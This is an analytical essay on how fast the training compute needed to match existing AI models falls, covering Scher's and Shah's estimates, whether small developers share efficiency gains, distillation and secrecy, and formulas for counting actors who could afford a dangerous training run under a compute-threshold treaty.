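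In an appendix to the paper, Ho and colleagues measure catch-up progress more directly. They took a narrow band of capability, found the first model in it, and then looked for later models in the band that used less compute than any before them. They fitted a line through these models to get a yearly rate. Repeating this for ten bands gave rates of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400, with a median of 10.

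They consider this method quite unreliable, because each band contains only 6 to 12 models. The bands also overlap, so the ten results are not independent. The rates of 300 and 400 come from neighbouring bands that share two-thirds of their range. Without those two rates, the median is 7.5.

Comparing two models released close together can give even stranger rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

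### Scher's lines through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher, lead author of the draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, applied much the same direct method to recent models. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises the results in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took training compute from Epoch AI and capability from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averaged ten benchmarks.

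A score of 20 on the index shows how the method works. GPT-4 scored 21.5, so it is the first model in the series, in March 2023. Scher's data contain 51 models that scored at least 20. He kept only those that had used less compute than every earlier model on the list, which left eight, the last of them from July 2025. He plotted their compute against their release dates, with each step on the compute scale representing a factor of ten, and drew the best straight line through the points. The line falls by 0.93 orders of magnitude a year:

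**10^0.93 ≈ 8.6 times less compute each year**

That amounts to about a 150-fold fall in the training compute needed over the 28 months. If training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, training a model with a similar score would have taken about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP by July 2025.

Scher repeated this for other scores and gave each a weight according to how much he trusted it.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period covered | Yearly fall in compute | Weight |
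|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
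| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2.1× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 5.7× | 0 |

The median of these rates is 16. Scher calculates their weighted mean in orders of magnitude, gets 57, and rounds it to 60.

The weighted mean of 60 is far above the median of 16 largely because of one row, the series for a score of 45. That series starts with Grok-3, which took an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve that much in a week. Without this row, the weighted mean falls to about 25 and the median stays at 16, so the median is the better summary of his data.

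Errors in the compute figures can also inflate the rates. If Epoch AI has underestimated a model's compute, the model looks unusually efficient and is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200 because of a few such models, and he corrected their figures before publishing.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimates that Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and did better on the benchmarks. That 11-fold saving corresponds to about 47-fold per year. Because both models come from the same company, differences between companies' methods can't explain the saving. But this is only one pair of models, and Scher chose it partly because both were unusually efficient when they came out.

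Taking other research into account, Scher's own estimate of catch-up progress is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged this analysis in a public exchange with Scher. He first argued that the high rates came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3. In his view, their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so later developers could match them with much less compute without having made much algorithmic progress.

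Scher replied that scores of 30, 35 and 40 also gave high rates, although neither model affected those lines. When he repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he still preferred the median because removing two models had lowered the mean so much.

However, individual rows can change a lot when Scher leaves out a single model. For a score of 40, the rate of 17 can fall to 8.5 or rise to about 17,000, presumably because the series would then start with a model that took much more compute to train. Shah argued that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact numbers, but most of them were still well above the 3 he had previously believed.

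Shah also suggested using one rate for catching up with inefficient models such as Grok-3 and another for catching up with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This would help in counting actors, because the leading models are most likely to reach a dangerous capability first. However, these companies publish little about their training compute, so many of their models are missing from the data. Scher thinks that including OpenAI's o1, for example, might have made the line for Grok-3's level less steep, but Shah expects that missing models usually make the measured rate too low.

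Another reason he thought Scher's rates were too high was that test questions leak into training data and developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues had tested whether tuning inflates scores. They compared benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they don't, and found that models looked 0.12 capability units better on the first group. The difference could easily have arisen by chance. If it is real, the formula above converts it into compute:

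**e^(0.12 / 0.168) ≈ 2**

If newer models had all of this advantage and older ones had none, tuning would make the newer models look twice as efficient as they are. A measured rate of 16 per year would really be 8 if it was measured over one year, or about 11 if it was measured over two. An effect of this size would lower Scher's median noticeably, but not to 3. The effect could be larger for some models, since the test used only 19 benchmarks and compared averages.

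Shah's other reason was that recent models often reason at length before answering. They may need less compute to train partly because they use more each time they run. In Scher's comparison of the Qwen models, the newer one generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, and the older one generated 8.5 million. He estimates that completing the index cost around $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

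The commercial prices are misleading here. The newer model has about 3 billion active parameters, compared with 72 billion for the older one, so each token takes much less computation. Assuming two operations per active parameter per token, the newer model needed roughly a third as much inference compute in total, even though it generated seven times as many tokens. But other reasoning models are much larger, and their extra tokens could easily outweigh any saving.

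Scher counts reasoning methods as algorithmic progress and thinks their extra running costs rarely matter for catastrophic risk, because most attackers could afford them. He cites a study in which language models developed software exploits for about $24 per exploit. Shah replies that models cannot yet carry out a catastrophic attack for so little money, so the cost of the harder tasks they can almost do is more relevant.

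Who is right depends on the attack. Generating a million tokens of laboratory advice with a model like DeepSeek-V3 costs only cents, so longer answers would hardly reduce the number of actors who could afford them. But if an attack needs a trillion tokens, and a cheaper model would have to write ten times as many to succeed, some actors could train that model but not use it at the necessary scale.

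Despite these objections, Shah agreed with Scher that 3 is too low for catch-up progress.

### Their forecasts for September 2026

Both men based their forecasts on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. It took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index. They predicted the lowest training compute of any model that would score at least 65 by 29 September 2026.

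| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× |
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |

Their central forecasts are surprisingly close given how much they disagreed. Shah expected this measure to overstate real catch-up progress, for the reasons he gave earlier.

A run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP could train a model with 3 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $600,000, compared with over $7 million for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

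The deadline has passed, but nobody can use the published index to settle the forecasts because Artificial Analysis has changed the tests. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0, in January 2026, dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The Decoder reported that the highest score fell from 73 to 50 with the new version. A model could therefore be much better than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and still score below 65.

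In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three more tests, removed another and gave more weight to tasks in which a model works as an agent. The index is now at version 5.0.1 and combines nine tests, including long office projects and scientific work done through a computer terminal.

Someone would have to run the old tests on the most efficient recent models to settle the forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is a rough substitute. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that model a score of 144. The model ranked 10th of 142 when it came out and now ranks 100th of 242, so about a hundred models score at least as high. The ranking doesn't show whether any of them took only 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. An analyst would have to estimate the training compute of the smallest ones, and no one seems to have published such estimates.

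### How much of the gain comes from data

A rate of 10 or more is hard to explain through better algorithms alone. In the same newsletter, Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At a rate of 10, DeepSeek's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. DeepSeek-V3 does have new design features, such as a mixture of experts, but Ho doubts that such changes could account for a factor of a million.

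He thinks better training data explains most of the rest. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web text. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add text written by other models, much of it aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including practice tasks that a computer can mark. Ho also notes that models improved considerably over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data could explain.

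The evidence is not conclusive. Some studies found fast progress even after trying to exclude models trained on other models' outputs. Ho's attempt to separate the sources of progress pointed towards data, but small changes to the calculation could reverse the result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers another explanation, that a few innovations save more compute in larger training runs. Ho thinks both explanations are probably partly right.

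If progress comes mainly from data, it will be uneven across capabilities. Developers pay for data on programming, mathematics and office work because customers want those skills, and benchmarks test the same skills. The compute needed for them may therefore fall much faster than the compute needed for a task like troubleshooting the production of a virus, particularly if developers remove dangerous biological material from their data. But a group that collected good data on one dangerous task could make faster progress on it than one would predict from any benchmark. The group would then also have to pay for the data, and the cost formula includes only compute.

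### Which rate to use

For catch-up progress, 10 is a reasonable central value. It is both the median of the direct estimates by Ho and colleagues and Ho's best guess in the newsletter, where he gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Scher's median of 16 is higher, but tuning to benchmarks has probably inflated it.

Scher's longest series also suggest a value near 10. The series for scores of 5, 15 and 20 each cover at least 28 months, and they give rates of 16, 11 and 8.6 respectively. The rate for a score of 20 is the most useful, because GPT-4 was probably the first model to reach that score. Weaker models had probably reached the lower scores before GPT-4, but Scher had no usable data for them. The series with much higher rates cover 13 months or less, so they provide little evidence about whether such a pace could last for years.

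The older rate of 3 is not necessarily inconsistent with 10. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If pre-training improved threefold a year for two years and reasoning added a single tenfold gain in that time, the combined yearly rate would be

**√(3 × 3 × 10) ≈ 9.5**

Some of the recent progress may therefore have been a one-off improvement. Unless developers find another method as valuable as reasoning, the rate could fall back towards 3.

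None of these estimates covers models from 2026. Epoch AI's list of its publications on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no new estimate of the rate since Ho's newsletter in February.

The right value also depends on the question.

| Question | Suggested rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the compute needed to match an existing model fall? | 10, also trying 3 and 20 | Direct estimates from recent models |
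| When will leading developers reach a new capability? | 6, also trying 3 and 9 | Models at the frontier |
| How much did pre-training improve between 2012 and 2023? | 3 | Ho's 2024 study |
| How far should a cautious regulator lower a compute limit each year? | 20 to 50 | Upper part of the plausible range |

The last row uses a high rate because overestimating progress would lead a regulator to restrict some harmless training runs, while underestimating it could let somebody train a dangerous model without breaking the limit. Barnett adds that a falling limit eventually becomes impossible to enforce, for instance if a single consumer chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

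The rate should also match the model used to set C0. If that model is inefficient, like Grok-3, the compute required should fall steeply at first, as other developers find ways to reach the same capability with less. C0 already reflects much of that reduction if it is based on an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3. Applying a rate measured from inefficient models would then count the reduction twice, so a value between 3 and 10 is safer.

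## Checking whether smaller actors get the same efficiency gains

The cost formula divides the compute threshold by the same a^t for every actor. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) makes explicit the underlying assumption that better hardware and algorithms help everyone, whatever their budget. This is roughly right for hardware, since a small company can rent the same H100 as a large one. It is less clearly right for algorithms, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs and leading developers can keep their best methods secret.

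### Methods that work better at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the main experimental evidence. It compares small language models trained with and without the improvements that developers adopted between 2012 and 2023, changing one component at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed error. Most changes cut the required compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

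The researchers then compared designs at several sizes. Before transformers, the standard language model was the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A transformer can look directly at all the earlier tokens. Each curve below gives the error above the unavoidable minimum for a training compute of C:

**LSTM error ≈ 39.7 / C^0.067**

**transformer error ≈ 86.2 / C^0.093**

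The transformer's larger exponent means its error falls faster as compute grows. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an error 3.4 above the minimum, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 above it. Changes to the transformer since 2017 hardly affected the exponent, so they seem to help small and large runs about equally.

One other change depended on scale. Developers once followed a rule that put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that they should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. By the researchers' formula, this rebalancing saves a factor of only 1.2 in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 in one of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that larger size, they estimate a total gain of

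**352 (transformers) × 3.7 (rebalancing) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400**

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this total, measured in orders of magnitude. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement Moore's law would give over ten years.

The estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, about 65,000 times less than the run being predicted. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so the evidence that large runs gained more is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the difference.

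### Why this lowers the count of small actors

The fitted curves imply that the gain from the two scale-dependent changes rises roughly in proportion to the cube root of training compute. A run with a thousandth of the compute therefore gets about a tenth of the gain.

Suppose that three years of progress at a rate of 10 produce a 1,000-fold gain for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and that all of it depends on scale in this way. A run of B FLOP then gets a gain of

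**1,000 × (B / 10^26)^(1/3)**

An actor can match the old capability when B multiplied by this gain reaches the original threshold. The table compares the result with a uniform gain of 1,000. It uses the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour and assumes hardware prices stay the same.

| Original threshold | Compute needed, uniform gain | Cost | Compute needed, scale-dependent gain | Cost |
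|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 | $1,900 | 1.8 × 10^22 | $34,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 | $19,000 | 10^23 | $190,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^23 | $190,000 | 5.6 × 10^23 | $1.1 million |

For the highest threshold, actors with budgets between $190,000 and $1.1 million drop out of the count. If the number of actors doubled each time the price halved, the count would be 82% lower. The correction is larger for lower thresholds because those runs are further from the size at which the gain was 1,000.

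This is close to a worst case for small actors, since some of the progress would probably help them as much as it helps larger ones. The correction also depends on where the rate comes from. Direct estimates of catch-up progress compare models trained with little compute to older models trained with more, so they already include any disadvantage of being small. The series that begins with GPT-4 goes down to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. An analyst who uses a direct estimate of 10 therefore doesn't need to correct it in that range, but should expect slower progress below it. A rate measured only on the largest models needs correcting at much higher levels of compute.

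### Will future gains also depend on scale?

Small developers already use transformers and balance parameters against data, so these two changes can't give large developers a new advantage. The number of actors who could access enough compute depends on whether newer methods favor large developers.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives some reasons to think that some efficiency gains depend on scale. Among the gains that the experimenters treated as independent of scale, the largest was a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts designs. But Forethought cites one study that puts this gain at a factor of 7 for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and another that puts it at a factor of 20 for a run of 10^20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute. Training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers may also need a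 minimum scale, since a model that never answers correctly gets no rewards to learn from. Forethought considers this likely but says that nobody has measured it cleanly.

Using an earlier version of the experimental results, Forethought estimates that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with about every 7 months as runs actually grew. That is a 1.9-fold gain per year instead of 3.3-fold. Almost all of the progress at 10^18 FLOP came from the transformer, so a small developer who already used transformers would have gained much less.

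Better data may help small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but became harmful with enough compute. If recent progress has come mainly from data, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects, results about model designs from before 2023 may overstate the disadvantage of small actors today.

An appendix to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, states the issue formally. Researchers usually assume that

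**capability = A × T**

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, the appendix considers

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

Under this alternative formula, better algorithms stop helping a developer once A exceeds T. Suppose A is 1,000. A developer with a T of 1,000 reaches a capability of 1,000,000 under both formulas. A developer with a T of 10 reaches 10,000 under the usual formula but only 100 under the alternative. Raising A further would not help this second developer until it got more compute.

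Cunningham and colleagues say the experiments show conclusively that the usual formula is wrong. That seems too strong for experiments on such small models, although the formula is a simplification. They also point out that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute might concentrate on methods for small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. A treaty that capped training runs could therefore lead to some of the improvements in small runs that would make the cap less effective.

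### The argument that cheap models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a more favourable conclusion for small developers. All three also worked on the experiments with LSTMs and transformers. They compare a leading developer, whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The gap between their models' errors is

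**gap = 1,070 / (meek compute)^0.155 − 1,070 / (leader's compute)^0.155**

where compute means effective compute. Each further reduction in error takes more compute than the last, so the leader's extra spending buys less and less. Both errors approach the same minimum, and the gap eventually closes.

The table applies their figures to a starting budget of 10^20 FLOP. The last column assumes that the meek developer's algorithms improve only 1.9-fold a year, Forethought's rate for small runs, while the leader's still improve 2.8-fold.

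| Years after both spend $1,000 | Leader's spending | Gap with equal progress | Gap with slower progress for the meek developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If both developers progress at the same rate, the gap is largest after 3.3 years. Slower progress by the meek developer delays convergence but doesn't prevent it. The last row is impossible in practice because the leader would have to spend about as much as the whole world economy produces in a year. If the leader's spending stopped growing, the gap would close sooner.

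The number of dangerous actors depends more on when the meek developer reaches a fixed capability than on this gap. If the developer needs 1,000 times more effective compute to reach it, that takes 5.1 years with equal efficiency gains and 7.1 years at the slower rate.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, shows that convergence depends on the measure. If a score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, both developers eventually approach it and the gap disappears. If a score has no maximum, the gap usually persists, and closes only if the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. For example, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion almost every time, so a stronger chess program has little left to gain against humans, but it can still improve against other programs.

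Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon requires a roughly fixed level of capability, and Fogelson and colleagues expect many small developers to reach such thresholds eventually. But there is no obvious maximum to the number of targets an attacker can hit or to how well it can adapt to active defenders. A small actor could have the basic capability and still be unable to overcome a defender with much better models.

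The leader also keeps its advantage for longer in attacks with many steps. A model that completes each step 90% of the time will complete 20 independent steps 12% of the time, while one that completes each step 99% of the time will succeed 82% of the time. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so going from 90% to 99% could take a small developer many years.

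The recent evidence for convergence is mostly about running models rather than training them. Gundlach and colleagues found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models on a knowledge test. When they used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, although they considered the data inconclusive. A company can spend heavily to train a model and then charge little to use it, so low prices don't show that small developers can train good models.

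They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from rewards or from text written by other models. The argument assumes that every developer imitates the same body of human text, but these newer training methods can take a model beyond that text. Their conclusion that small actors eventually catch up seems sound for a fixed capability, but their model is not a reliable way to predict how soon that will happen.

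### Secrecy and publication

Actors can't use a method they don't know about, even if it works well at every scale. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies may keep their algorithms and data private, or develop improvements that only work with their own systems. Small developers would then improve more slowly. As long as some progress became public, they would still catch up on measures with a maximum, but possibly much later.

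If a small actor learns each method d years late, it needs a^d times as much compute as the cost formula gives. With an a of 10, a six-month delay multiplies the compute needed by 3.2 and a one-year delay multiplies it by ten. But catch-up rates measured on past models already include the effect of secrecy in those years. An analyst should therefore add a delay only if the actor learns of new methods later than the companies in the data did, or if secrecy has increased since.

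Some developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish their methods. Meta and DeepSeek released extensive details of how they trained Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 used 17 of the innovations it catalogued, five of which DeepSeek had developed itself. An actor with no research programme of its own can read these reports, so one leading open-weight developer may affect how widely methods spread more than several secretive companies do.

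Published methods still take skill to use. The paper on the LSTM experiments reports that scaling up a transformer with one older optimizer was nearly impossible when processing more than 128 sequences at a time. It also notes that researchers took many years to learn how to scale transformers well. Companies acquire some of this knowledge when they hire experienced staff, but a small group may waste much of its compute on failed runs. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the yearly efficiency gain small teams lose this way, so any adjustment for it would be a guess.

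### Distillation from stronger models

Distillation lets an actor benefit from secret methods without learning what they are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and neither claim shows how much distillation improved those companies' models.

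If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion, only about 0.2% of the text that DeepSeek used to train V3. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost $320,000. Many companies that could never train the original model could afford that, though managing thousands of false accounts takes some organisation.

Developers have tried to prevent this. Anthropic says the three companies violated its terms of service and regional access restrictions, so those rules alone did not stop them. OpenAI has shown users only summaries of its models' reasoning since it released o1 in 2024, which leaves imitators less to copy. Such measures can protect only closed models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and use it as the teacher. Generating 32 billion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost around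 $4,500 if the chips ran as efficiently as in training.

Distillation probably accounts for part of the measured rate of catch-up progress. If developers became much better at preventing it, the rate could fall for capabilities that only closed models have. Distillation may also transfer dangerous knowledge less well than ordinary skills, because a closed model with effective safeguards would refuse many of the relevant questions.

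### The compute needed to discover new methods

If the leaders became more secretive, other actors would have to discover more methods themselves. Barnett examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute used in the experiments reported in its original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, which would cost less than $100 at current H100 rental prices. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute, mostly because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently and didn't require training a full model. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train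 GPT-2, or to hardware as fast as eight H100s.

These figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. They also exclude methods that companies developed but never published. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have designed experiments that used less.

Small experiments can also fail to show a method's value. The two ways of balancing parameters and data perform almost equally well at 10^20 FLOP, so a laboratory limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to switch. The transformer's value was easier to recognise, because its advantage over the LSTM was already about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs.

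The compute used to discover algorithmic innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among those that needed a significant amount. If that growth continued to 2028, discovering a typical innovation of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. It would cost $1.9 million, as much as training a model at the lowest threshold in the worked example. Small actors would then depend more on what others publish, release or fail to protect.

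### AI systems that do the research

AI systems could raise the rate of algorithmic progress by doing more of the research themselves. For this to become a self-sustaining acceleration, better models would have to speed up research enough to keep progress accelerating without more staff or more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16-point improvement since early 2025, that is

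**4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09**

or about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain may be lower still. But they also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The developers who already have the most compute would probably benefit first from automated research, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company could keep its automated researchers, and any methods they discovered, to itself. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers with similar technical skill could end up with very different capabilities.

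Private acceleration would let the first actor reach a dangerous capability sooner, but it wouldn't reduce the compute anyone else needs for that capability until the methods leaked, the company released a model, or others distilled it. An analyst who raised *a* for every actor as soon as research accelerated would therefore overcount small actors at first, perhaps by a lot.

Some evidence suggests that the richest developers' advantage in automated research is still limited. In a test of AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model, spending more than a few thousand dollars per run brought almost no further improvement. Human researchers cost more at first but continued to find improvements. If other research tasks follow the same pattern, a small group could already get most of the benefit of using agents.

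That would matter more if someone released the weights of a model that was good at AI research. Besides the chips to run the model, a small group could rent eight H100s for experiments for about $16,000 a month. Hardware of that speed would have been enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied. The group might then rediscover some of the methods leading developers had kept secret.

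## Calculating how the count changes with the assumptions

An analyst can use a threshold, a set of budgets and two rates of progress to calculate the year in which each actor will be able to afford a dangerous training run. The count for any given year is the number of actors who can afford one by then.

### Years until an actor can afford the run

Let B be the largest training run an actor could pay for today, in FLOP. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour, $1.9 million gives a B of 10^24. Each year, cheaper chips multiply what the same money buys by h, and better methods divide the compute required by a. The actor can afford the run when

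B × h^t = C0 / a^t

Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

**t = log(C0 / B) / log(a × h)**

Only the ratio of C0 to B matters. An actor with $1.9 million faces a hundredfold gap if the capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and an actor with $190 million faces the same gap if it takes 10^28 FLOP. The table uses this hundredfold gap and an h of 1.3.

| Algorithmic progress (a) | Yearly fall in cost | Years to close a hundredfold gap | Change in the date if C0 is wrong by a factor of ten |
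|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3× | 17.6 | 8.8 years |
| 3 | 3.9× | 3.4 | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 13× | 1.8 | 0.9 years |
| 16 | 21× | 1.5 | 0.8 years |
| 60 | 78× | 1.1 | 0.5 years |

The higher the rate already is, the less raising it changes the date. Raising it from 3 to 10 brings the date forward by about 19 months, while raising it from 16 to 60 brings it forward by less than six. Whether the old figure of 3 is wrong therefore matters more here than the long dispute over whether catch-up progress is nearer 16 or 60.

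The last column helps in deciding which input deserves more work. A tenfold error in the threshold shifts the date by the same number of years however large the gap is, while an error in the rate shifts it more when the gap is larger. The threshold therefore matters more for an actor who is only a factor of ten short, since a tenfold error could mean that the actor already has enough compute. For a capability that is ten orders of magnitude away, the rate matters far more.

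The choice of h barely matters unless algorithms improve slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price Performance* examined 470 chips released between 2006 and 2021. It found that FLOP per second per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the chips typically used in machine-learning research and every 2.95 years for the top chips of the time. With hardware gains alone, closing a hundredfold gap would take 14 years at the first rate and 20 at the second. If a is 10, the times needed at the two rates differ by less than a month.

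Larger errors in h are possible. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises estimates that mix number formats, comparing a new chip's 4-bit speed with an old chip's 16-bit speed, and finds that they are nearly double its own. That mistake would raise an h of 1.3 to roughly 1.7 and shorten the wait at an a of 3 from 3.4 years to 2.8. Rising rents can lengthen the wait. In 2026 they reduced h to about 0.74 for anyone renting H100s. If that continued, which seems unlikely, the wait would be 5.8 years at an a of 3 and 2.3 years at an a of 10.

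The formula also holds each actor's budget constant. This may be reasonable for a university or a small company, but it is clearly wrong for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises an estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. If a budget grows by a factor of g each year, the formula becomes

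**t = log(C0 / B) / log(a × h × g)**

For leaders looking for a new capability, the frontier rate of about 6 is a better value for a. At that rate, a leader with a constant budget would close a hundredfold gap in 2.2 years. If its budget for a single run grew as fast as Anthropic's total spending, it would close the gap in 1.3 years, or in 1.5 years if the budget grew as fast as OpenAI's.

### From dates to a count

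Turning these dates into a count requires knowing how budgets are distributed, which nobody has measured. Quantities like wealth and company size are commonly assumed to follow a power law. If budgets do too, the number of actors above a given budget falls by a fixed factor each time the budget rises tenfold. For illustration, if that factor is also ten and 500 actors can afford 10^26 FLOP today, then 5,000 can afford 10^25 and 50,000 can afford 10^24. These counts roughly match the earlier guesses of at least 500, thousands and tens of thousands of organisations.

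With this distribution, the count grows exactly as fast as the cost falls:

**N(t) = N(0) × (a × h)^t**

The table gives the number of actors who could afford each capability two years from now, with an h of 1.3.

| Threshold today | Actors now | No algorithmic progress | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 16 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50,000 | 85,000 | 760,000 | 8.5 million | 22 million | 300 million |
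| 10^25 FLOP | 5,000 | 8,500 | 76,000 | 850,000 | 2.2 million | 30 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 | 850 | 7,600 | 85,000 | 220,000 | 3 million |

Lowering the threshold tenfold always multiplies the count by ten. Raising a, the yearly growth factor for algorithmic efficiency, from 3 to 10 multiplies the count by 3.3 after one year, 11 after two and 37 after three. So it is worth refining the estimate of the threshold first for forecasts of less than two years, and the estimate of a first for longer ones.

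The shape of the distribution matters just as much. If a tenfold fall in price only about tripled the number of actors, the count for 10^26 FLOP at an a of 10 would be 6,500 after two years instead of 85,000. The real distribution probably has clusters as well. There are a few states and giant companies at the top, then many ordinary firms, then far more individuals, and the count would jump as each group became able to afford the compute.

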